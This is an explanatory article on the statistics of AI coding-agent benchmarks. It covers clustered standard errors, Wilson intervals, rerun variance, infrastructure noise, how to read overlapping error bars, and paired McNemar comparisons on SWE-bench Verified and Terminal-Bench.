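The formula for tasks like these also assumes that the tasks are independent of each other. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories, and an agent that copes well with Django's code may do well on many Django tasks at once. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − M)(s′ − M)

Here M is the mean score, s and s′ are the scores of two different tasks from the same group, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

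Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analyzed 129 public SWE-bench Verified submissions and found that differences between repositories made up 3.4% of the variance in a typical submission's results. Even this small share increases the standard error considerably when each repository supplies many tasks. For groups of m tasks, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of variance between groups. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the 12 repositories, m would be about 42 and the factor about 1.5. The real split is uneven, which makes the factor larger.

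Whether to apply this factor depends on what "tasks like these" means. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recommends a bootstrap that resamples tasks within each repository if new tasks would come from the same repositories in the same proportions. If tasks from one repository share features that raise or lower all their results together, it recommends resampling whole repositories.

Twelve groups is a small number for the second method. When Qiu tested it on samples of 40 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score only 82% of the time when the tasks came from four repositories, and 53% when they came from two. Taking ρ from earlier submissions and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to 94% or 95%. This correction requires no new runs, because many per-task results on SWE-bench Verified are public.

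### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

The intervals so far also rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small for this approximation. Terminal-Bench has only 66 to 89 tasks, depending on the version.

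The normal approximation was tested on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. The simulation drew 100 success rates evenly between 0 and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. This produced 80,000 simulated evaluations, and the whole exercise was repeated five times. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they performed worse with fewer questions.

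The normal approximation works worst near 0 and 100%, because it calculates the standard error from the observed score. An agent that solves every task has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval has zero width. Slightly lower scores can produce intervals that extend past 100%. The bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval for a perfect score, because resampling results that contain no failures can't produce a failure.

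For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

It moves the centre towards 50% and keeps some width even at a perfect score. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. This produces a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and the interval is its middle 95%. Here is the Wilson interval beside the normal approximation for a single run of 89 tasks:

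| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (83.1%) | 75.4% to 90.9% | 74.0% to 89.5% |
| 85 (95.5%) | 91.2% to 99.8% | 89.0% to 98.2% |
| 89 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 95.9% to 100% |

At GPT-5.5's score, the Wilson formula moves the interval down by 1.4 points and barely changes its width. This shift matters less than the choice between ± 2.2 and ± 6.4, but it will matter more as scores approach 100%. Bowyer and colleagues concede that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks, so there is no need to decide how many questions are enough for the normal approximation.

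Neither alternative corrects the pooling mistake. The pooled intervals that Zhou and colleagues found to be wrong in both directions were Wilson intervals. Grouped tasks also need a method that accounts for the groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every size.

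### How much reruns vary on SWE-bench Verified

The ten DeepSWE-preview runs used earlier to illustrate four kinds of margin come from a larger experiment. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in each of two harnesses, at both the model's recommended temperature and 0. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. The ± values below are standard deviations over ten runs.

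| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

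Within each configuration, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so a team that made only one run could have reported any score between the best and the worst. Results on individual tasks also varied a lot between runs, which the total scores don't show. In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would solve an estimated 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% only sometimes and 47.1% never.

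Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of them, but estimates from ten runs are too rough to show that the variation really increased. Attempts at temperature 0 still diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first differing token was the 5th at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the attempt.

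Lowering the temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so the test no longer measured the same agent. Miller advises against the practice even when it stops a model's answers from varying. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives an ICC of one third. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 100% and the ICC rises to 1. This removes the run-to-run noise, but a single run has the same margin of error for questions like these as before, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

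Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, because early differences have more time to build up. But as long as tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a whole run's score can't exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 2.2 points on 500 tasks, no matter how different the attempts look.

All twelve standard deviations come from rerunning the same 500 tasks, so they don't include task-sampling noise. Neither does the 95% confidence interval for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, 31.4% ± 0.7. A standard deviation of 1.0 points over 500 tasks implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.77. With that ICC and ten trials per task, the interval for performance on similar tasks is ± 3.6, without accounting for the grouping of tasks into 12 repositories.

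### Differences in the setup

Trials also run on a particular computer system, with a certain amount of memory and a time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that started when the company's engineers could not match the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. In their setup, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure faults, most of them unrelated to the model.

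Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a recommended amount of processor time and memory. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the provider behind the official leaderboard tolerated short overruns. Anthropic's engineers therefore ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

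Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement of the recommended resources to 2.1% at three times those resources. The score stayed within the noise (p = 0.40), since most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points, so the agent was solving tasks that it previously couldn't. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

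The gap between the strictest and loosest settings was 6 points (p < 0.01). SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Standard leaderboard margins leave such differences out, because every trial behind a score normally uses the same setup. If a tight memory limit lowers an agent's success rate by 6 points, it does so in every run. The runs still agree with each other, and their standard deviation does not reveal the loss. In terms of the variance formula, differences between setups add a third part:

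variance = S + (B + W/k) / n

S is the variance between setups. With only one setup, running more trials or tasks doesn't reduce S, and the data can't show how large it is. If two laboratories each made 25 runs of GPT-5.5 on the 89 tasks, one with strict limits and one with none, each would report a margin of about ± 1.0 for these tasks, but their scores could still be 6 points apart.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) discusses the same error in tests of whether language models can count the items in a list. An experimenter who varies only the lists treats everything else about the test as if it made no difference, so the resulting margin of error is only a lower bound. Psychologists and linguists call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy.

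Some of the missing variation is easy to include. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though they did not measure this. If evaluators spread their runs over several days, the effect varies between runs and contributes to the standard deviation. Averaging over memory limits makes less sense, because the limit partly determines what the benchmark measures. It is better to publish the limit and use the same one for every agent.

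Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until evaluators document and match their setups. This threshold is low for Terminal-Bench. Anthropic puts ordinary binomial intervals at 1 to 2 points, but even the pooled interval for 445 Terminal-Bench trials is ± 3.5 points, and that doesn't include any difference between setups.

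## What overlapping error bars show, for each kind of bar

On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 has 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 has 78.9% ± 2.5. The first bar runs from 81.2% to 85.6% and the second from 76.4% to 81.4%, so they overlap by 0.2 points. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, as they almost certainly are, two equally good agents would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. In that case, the rule many readers use, that two results don't reliably differ if their error bars overlap, gives the wrong answer here.

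Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health-science journals that made this mistake, treating 95% intervals that just touch as the threshold of significance. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still warns ecologists against the overlap rule.

### Why bars can overlap when results differ

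Two error bars overlap when the gap between the scores is smaller than the sum of their margins. That sum overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because two independent errors rarely both reach the full margin in opposite directions. About half the time, both scores err in the same direction, and the errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

For independent results it is the variances that add, so

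SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors of two results combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If they are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, the standard error of the difference is the long side, so it is always less than their sum. If each standard error is 1 point, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points, not 2.

When two results have equal standard errors and their 95% confidence intervals just touch, the scores are 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. Dividing by 1.41 shows that the difference is 2.77 times its own standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.006. Waiting for the bars to separate therefore sets a threshold about nine times stricter than 0.05. To reach 0.05, the scores need to be only 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 standard errors apart. At that distance the bars still overlap by 1.15 standard errors, or 0.59 of an arm (the part of a bar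 on one side of the score, equal in length to the margin).

Bars of one standard error lead to the opposite mistake, which is to treat a small gap between them as convincing evidence of a difference. When the bars just touch, the scores are 2 standard errors apart, and 2 / 1.41 = 1.41 gives a p-value of 0.16. The gap has to reach 0.77 of an arm before p falls to 0.05.

For each kind of bar, half of the rule holds even when the two standard errors are unequal. If the 95% intervals of two independent results don't overlap, the difference is always significant at the 5% level. If their standard-error bars overlap, the difference is never significant at that level. The difference may or may not be significant when 95% intervals overlap a little or standard-error bars don't quite meet, as often happens with close results on leaderboards.

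*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study in ecology, made 10,000 comparisons of samples from identical populations and found that the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. Declaring a difference only when the intervals separated would therefore have given a false alarm in 0.5% of cases, compared with the 5% that an ordinary test allows. This stricter rule also misses more real differences.

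Readers need to know the number of runs to judge from standard-deviation bars whether two agents' means differ, because more runs make the means more certain but don't shorten the bars. With n runs per agent and equal SDs, the standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/n). If the bars just touch, the means are 2 SDs apart, which is √(2n) standard errors, or about 2.4 for three runs and 4.5 for ten.

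| Kind of bar | p-value when two bars just touch | What the bars look like at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.006 | overlap of 0.59 of an arm |
| standard error | 0.16 | gap of 0.77 of an arm |
| standard deviation, 3 runs each | 0.07 | gap of 0.27 of an arm |
| standard deviation, 5 runs each | 0.01 | overlap of 0.54 of an arm |
| standard deviation, 10 runs each | 0.0003 | overlap of 1.06 arms |

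All rows assume independent results with equal margins, and the first two also assume many measurements. In the last row, each mean lies inside the other result's bar, but the difference is borderline significant.

*Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) turns the top two rows into rules that are easier to remember. Two results differ at about the 5% level if their 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the average arm length, or if their standard-error bars have a gap of at least one average arm length. The rules work when each result rests on at least ten values and neither arm is more than twice as long as the other. They are slightly cautious, since an overlap of exactly half the average arm length gives a p-value of 0.038.

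The Terminal-Bench leaderboard contains that exact case. In Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 scores 78.2% ± 2.4 and Opus 4.8 scores 74.6% ± 2.4. If these are 95% intervals, the bars overlap by 1.2 points, half of the ± value, and the p-value for the difference is 0.038.

Many coding papers report only three runs, which changes the rules for reading overlap. According to *Error bars in experimental biology*, 95% intervals from three values each can overlap by a whole arm at p = 0.05, while standard-error bars need a gap of two arms. The rules differ because the t multiplier is much larger for three runs.

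A reader can calculate whether two scores differ significantly instead of judging by overlap. For two 95% intervals from many measurements, the difference is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Cumming describes a way to do the same calculation by drawing, which he credits to Sall. Each mean is the centre of a circle whose radius is the 95% margin. If the circles cross at right angles, p is 0.05, because the two radii and the line between the means form the right-angled triangle of Pythagoras' theorem. If the circles overlap more than this, p is above 0.05. The method works for margins of any size.

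### GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.8

The two agents at the start of this section differ by 83.4 − 78.9 = 4.5 points, and the margin on that difference is √(2.2² + 2.5²) = 3.33. If the printed margins are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 7.8 points. The standard error of the difference is then 3.33 / 1.96 = 1.70. The difference is 2.65 times its standard error, which gives p = 0.008.

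The next table repeats the calculation for other meanings of the ± sign. The standard deviation and half-range rows assume five runs, and the half-range row is approximate.

| If the printed margins are | Difference and its 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals for run-to-run noise | 4.5 ± 3.3 | 0.008 |
| standard deviations | 4.5 ± 3.4 | 0.02 |
| half the range | 4.5 ± 3.0 | 0.01 |
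| standard errors | 4.5 ± 6.5 | 0.18 |

The bars overlap by the same 0.2 points in every row, so you can't tell from the overlap whether the p-value is 0.008 or 0.18. The p-value depends on what the ± margin represents. The comparison is inconclusive only if the margin is a standard error, but it is too large to be one for a benchmark of this size. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 is ahead under every interpretation that remains plausible.

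GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI is ahead on these 89 tasks. The printed margins cover only random variation between trials, which is independent for the two agents, so the formula for independent results applies even though both attempted the same tasks. Margins that included the choice of tasks would need different treatment, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores together. The printed margins leave out that choice, so they can't show whether GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI would also win on other command-line tasks.

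### Two temperatures, ten runs each

Standard deviation bars can overlap much more and still be consistent with a real difference. In the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored 23.9% ± 1.4 at temperature 0.6 and 22.3% ± 1.8 at temperature 0, with standard deviations as the margins. The bars run from 22.5% to 25.3% and from 20.5% to 24.1%, so they overlap by 1.6 points, the same as the difference between the means.

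A t-test uses the same steps as before, with each SD first divided by √10:

SE of the difference = √(1.4²/10 + 1.8²/10) = 0.72

t = (23.9 − 22.3) / 0.72 = 2.2

With about 17 degrees of freedom, p is 0.04, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 3.1 points. A reader who mistook the margins for standard errors would get a p-value of 0.48 from the same figures.

This is weak evidence that temperature matters for Qwen3-32B. The published figures are rounded to one decimal place, so p could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.06. This comparison is also one of six between temperatures in the experiment, and more comparisons make it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. But a reader who saw the bars overlap and looked no further would have missed a possible effect worth investigating.

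Bjarnason and colleagues also report results for another model, Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% ± 1.1 and 63.8% ± 1.6 in nano-agent, and they describe the 0.3-point gap as well within the noise because the SDs are so large. Their conclusion is right, since a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.6, but the SDs overstate the uncertainty in the difference between the mean scores. With ten runs each, the standard error of that difference is only 0.6 points, so a gap of 1.3 points would have been significant even though it is about the size of the SDs.

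Overlapping SD bars do help show how often comparing single runs would get the order wrong. The difference between one Qwen3-32B run at each temperature has a mean of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of √(1.4² + 1.8²) = 2.3 points. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the run at temperature 0 would score higher about one time in four. Both this figure and the p-value matter to someone who plans to run an agent only once. Error bars for the mean alone can hide this variation between runs. In the experiments in *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020), people who saw only the uncertainty of the mean underestimated how much individual outcomes varied.

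### How researchers misjudge error bars

Experienced researchers are poor at judging significance from error bars. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure online, and 473 responded. The figure showed two means with error bars, and respondents had to move one mean until the two were just significantly different at p < 0.05.

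R Psychologist's *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* gives the average results across all three fields. Respondents who saw 95% confidence intervals put the means too far apart, at a p-value of 0.009, while those who saw standard-error bars put them too close together, at 0.109. The three fields did about equally well.

*Hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, a review of 32 studies, gives more detail on the task for the 162 psychologists. The fixed mean was a reaction time of 300 milliseconds. The correct position for the other mean was 454 milliseconds if the bars were confidence intervals and 614 if they were standard errors, about twice as far from the fixed mean. Only 15% of the psychologists in each version chose a position with a p-value between 0.025 and 0.10, which Belia and colleagues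 considered close enough. About a quarter made the bars just touch, whichever kind they had.

A third version showed standard-error bars for one group of people before and after a treatment. This version had no correct answer, because separate bars don't show how strongly the two sets of scores are related. Only three of 51 psychologists pointed out that information was missing.

The Research suggests that Belia and colleagues read too much into some of their results. The website asked respondents to place a mean, which may have encouraged them to attempt an impossible task that they would have approached more carefully elsewhere. Of the psychologists who saw confidence intervals, 63% left some overlap, perhaps because they understood that intervals can overlap when a difference is significant but didn't know by how much.

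These objections weaken the finding about what researchers understand, but not the finding about where they put the bars. People reading a leaderboard have to make the same judgement by eye, often without knowing what the bars represent. The second part of *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* reports a similar result from a field where researchers compare software on shared test sets. In informal polls, a large majority of scientists called two methods equivalent because their 95% bars overlapped, although the difference was significant.

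### What should evaluators plot?

Since readers judge overlap whether or not they should, statisticians disagree about which bars would mislead them least.

One objection to standard error bars is that they are the shortest inferential bars. Arawjo argues that AI developers who plot them make uncertainty look about half as large as it should, and that viewers treat a gap between the bars as near-certain proof of a difference. Cumming and Finch suspect that some researchers choose standard errors simply because the shorter bars look better.

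Cumming and Finch prefer 95% confidence intervals to standard errors because the meaning of a 95% interval doesn't depend on the number of runs. The results of Belia and colleagues also support using confidence intervals on leaderboards. People misread both kinds of bar, but they tend to overlook real differences with confidence intervals and to see differences that the data don't support with standard errors. The second mistake does more damage where companies advertise small leads.

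Overlap between 95% confidence intervals doesn't by itself mean that a lead is uncertain, as the Terminal-Bench example shows. In Arawjo's chart, GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner when the bars are standard errors, but the bars overlap when he widens them to 95% intervals. He treats this as a correction, though he accepts in a footnote that results with slightly overlapping intervals can differ significantly.

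Another proposal is to change the bars until the overlap rule becomes true. Two bars with arms of a × SE just touch at p = 0.05 if

a × (SE₁ + SE₂) = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For equal standard errors, a is 1.96 / √2 = 1.39, which makes each bar an 83.4% confidence interval. Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, proposed intervals of this kind for publications such as tables of school performance, where readers choose which schools to compare. In almost every scenario simulated in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test. Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the overlap rule a myth for every conventional kind of bar and wants authors to plot these intervals alongside or instead of the usual ones.

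For the two agents on Terminal-Bench, the comparison bars would be 83.4 ± 1.6 and 78.9 ± 1.8. They no longer overlap, and the gap of more than a point between the bars correctly indicates a significant difference.

The value of a depends on the ratio of the two standard errors, so no single set of bars is exact for every pair when that ratio varies. In *Calibrating error bars to ease group comparisons*, Miratrix compares four groups of different sizes with one control group and gets values of a from 1.39 to 1.64. Miratrix suggests 80% intervals as a rough compromise, but when two of these just touch, the p-value is 0.07 if the standard errors are equal and 0.12 for the most unequal pair in the example. The variation in a matters little on a leaderboard where every agent gets the same number of trials. The margins on the Terminal-Bench page range from 2.0 to 2.9 points, so a would vary only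 between 1.39 and 1.41.

Cumming's objection, that readers tend to assume an error bar is a 95% interval, is harder to answer. An 83.4% interval is about 30% shorter, so someone who missed the label would think each score more precise than it is. On leaderboards that don't label their margins, comparison intervals would add one more thing the margin could mean. They could work in a clearly captioned chart made only for comparing agents, but they would be a poor choice for the number after a ± sign.

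Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, object to the hard edges of error bars. When error bars are drawn on a bar chart, viewers think values inside the coloured column are more likely than values just above it. They also treat every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as ruled out. People react to p-values similarly. In seven of the eight studies that The Research reviewed on this point, confidence in a result dropped sharply once p passed a threshold such as 0.05.

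A gradient plot replaces the bar with a block of colour that is solid across the 95% interval and fades gradually beyond it. Arawjo reports that in a series of experiments by Correll and Gleicher, people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars, and that a later study had similar results. Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The colour is solid up to the ends of the 95% interval, then falls to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval.

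Gradient plots make it harder to treat the end of an interval as a boundary, but their solid blocks can still overlap. Arawjo suggests starting the fade at the 90% interval to reduce this problem. If two such blocks have equal standard errors and just touch, the p-value is 0.02. That is closer to 0.05 than the 0.006 for 95% intervals, but requiring that the blocks not overlap is still too strict a test. Gradients also can't be used in a table of numbers, where most people see these scores.

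For a printed score, a labelled 95% interval is the best of these options. It describes a single agent correctly, and a reader can combine two such intervals with a square root. For a chart meant to compare agents, Cumming and Finch recommend plotting the difference with its confidence interval. A reader who sees "4.5 ± 3.3" doesn't have to judge overlap and can see that the true difference could be as small as about one point.

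### When one result is significant and another is not

A related mistake is to compare whether two results are significant instead of comparing the results themselves. In a survey, Coulson, Healey, Fidler and Cumming showed researchers two invented studies of a new insomnia treatment. In one, the new treatment was better than the old one by 3.61 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 6.61. In the other, it was better by 2.23 points, with an interval from −1.41 to 5.87. Only the first result is significant, so the studies may seem to contradict each other.

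The two studies don't conflict. Their results differ by 1.38 points, and the margin for that difference is √(3.00² + 3.64²) = 4.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.57. The non-significant study strengthens the case for the treatment, because averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an advantage of about 3.1 ± 2.3 points. That interval excludes zero and is narrower than either study's own.

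This mistake is easy to make with coding agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, with a margin of 3.3 and a p-value of 0.002. Claude 5 Fable scores 2.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, with a margin of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.08. From these results, someone could report that a company's own harness helps GPT-5.5 but not Fable.

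That claim needs evidence that the two gains differ. Their difference is 5.2 − 2.7 = 2.5 points, with a margin of √(3.3² + 3.0²) = 4.5 and a p-value of 0.27. The harness may help GPT-5.5 more, help both models equally, or help Fable slightly more. The p-value of 0.08 also doesn't show that Claude Code gives Fable no advantage, since the interval for that gain runs from about −0.3 to 5.7 points.

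## Comparing two agents on the same tasks, and ranking many

Suppose agents A and B each make one run on the same 500 tasks. A solves 380 (76.0%) and B solves 360 (72.0%). The binomial formula gives 95% intervals of 72.3% to 79.7% for A and 68.1% to 75.9% for B. They overlap by almost 4 points, and the test for independent results puts the gap at p = 0.15. Most readers would call that a draw. But the task-by-task results contain more information than the two totals:

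| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 345 | 35 |
| A fails | 15 | 105 |

The agents get the same result on 450 tasks. On the other 50, which are called discordant, A wins 35 and B wins 15. If each discordant task were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time, so p drops from 0.15 to 0.007 for the same runs.

### Subtracting the shared difficulty

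The separate intervals are wide mainly because another 500 tasks might be easier or harder. But a harder set would lower both scores, and much of that change would disappear when you subtract one from the other. Miller gives the variance of the difference between two scores on the same n tasks:

variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

Var(A) and Var(B) are the variances of each agent's results across tasks. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. With one pass-or-fail trial per task, it is the share of tasks that both solve minus the product of the two pass rates. Here is the example in numbers:

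- Var(A) = 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182
- Var(B) = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202
- Cov(A, B) = 345/500 − 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.143

Without the covariance term, the standard error of the difference is √(0.384 / 500), or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval is 4.0 ± 5.4. Including the term reduces the standard error to √(0.098 / 500), or 1.4 points, and narrows the interval to 4.0 ± 2.7.

Pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 3.9. Each agent would have to attempt about 1,950 tasks to get the same precision from two separate sets. The saving is usually smaller. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models on four question-and-answer benchmarks, and the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. A and B agree more than most of those models did.

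The p-value of 0.007 comes from the exact McNemar test, which uses only the discordant tasks. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, with b the larger number, then

p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

For 35 heads in 50 tosses, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.0033 = 0.0066. The 345 tasks that both agents solved and the 105 that both failed do not affect it.

The exact test is slightly too strict, as Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) note in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. With 50 discordant tasks, a split of 32 to 18 gives p = 0.065 and a split of 33 to 17 gives p = 0.033. No split falls between these, so a 0.05 threshold gives a false alarm only 3.3% of the time. Fagerland et al. favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.0046 for A and B.

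The choice between the approximate and exact McNemar tests matters only in close cases. Two of the models that Kotawala compared were 0.46 points apart over 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one, so an analyst who picks the test after seeing both results can report the difference as significant or not significant at the 0.05 level.

### Several trials per task

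McNemar's test needs one result per agent per task. When there are several trials, a bootstrap can use them all, provided that it resamples whole tasks:

1. From a benchmark of 89 tasks, draw 89 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, keep every trial by both agents.
3. Calculate the two pass rates and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

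Drawing individual trials instead would repeat the pooling mistake, and drawing separate tasks for each agent would lose the pairing.

You can also calculate the standard error of the mean difference without resampling, by subtracting B's average on each task from A's and dividing the standard deviation of the 89 differences by √89. According to Wang, this calculation, the bootstrap and the sign test (which uses the same coin-tossing logic as McNemar's test) give practically the same answer.

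Pairing cancels difficulty that both agents share, but not an advantage concentrated in one kind of task. Kotawala found an extreme case in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models were 6.6 points apart, which is nearly 15 standard errors if all 12,032 questions are treated as independent. Most of that gap came from a few subjects, and it was about 2.6 standard errors after correcting for the grouping of questions by subject. A comparison on SWE-bench Verified needs the same correction if one agent beats the other mainly on Django tasks.

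### When pairing adds nothing

Pairing makes no difference if you only want to know which agent is better on these exact tasks. The two agents' run-to-run noise is independent, so its covariance is zero and the formula for independent results is correct. By that formula, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI led Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code by 4.5 ± 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Whether GPT-5.5 would also win on similar tasks depends on how strongly the two agents' success rates correlate across tasks. The leaderboard doesn't include this correlation, so the table shows what different values would imply, using an ICC of about 0.6 for each agent, which fits the printed margins.

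| Correlation of success rates | Lead on tasks like these, with 95% margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 ± 9.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 ± 7.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 ± 5.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 ± 4.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 4.5 ± 3.3 | 0.01 |

The lead is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is about 0.9 or higher. Anyone with the per-task results could calculate the actual correlation and would need only one line of this table.

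### Which noise is left after pairing

When a single agent's score is used to estimate how it would do on similar tasks, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating trials barely narrows the confidence interval. Wang finds that run-to-run noise is usually the larger source when two agents are compared on the same tasks, because subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes much of the task-sampling noise but none of the run-to-run noise.

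As a rough example, if two agents have the same pass rate p, an ICC of 0.6 and per-task success rates that correlate at 0.9, task sampling contributes 2 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.12 to the variance of the difference, in units of p(1 − p). With one trial per task, run-to-run noise contributes another 2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Running five trials per task cuts the noise contribution to 0.16, which shrinks the paired interval by 45% but the interval for either agent's own score by only 18%.

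Wang measured these components for all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 mathematics problems about 1,000 times, the task-sampling part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. The imbalance was greater on SWE-bench Verified among closely related models saved at different points in training. For those models, Wang's noise table gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points, whereas task sampling alone would give 0.22.

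In one of these training experiments, an unpaired analysis could not distinguish between two training methods. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

There is less evidence for coding agents from rival companies. Entries on the public SWE-bench leaderboard have one attempt per task, so Wang could measure only their total noise. The split between run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, run-to-run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and task-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Still, the arithmetic above suggests that evaluators comparing agents should not dismiss repeated trials just because they add little precision to a single score.

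### Thirty ranks on SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench maintainers publish the result of every submission on every task, so anyone can run paired tests on the whole leaderboard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, an audit of 254 submissions from 2023 to 2025 across four versions of the benchmark.

The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 of the tasks, and each solved 18 that the other missed. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so any differences in their scores come from the remaining 164.

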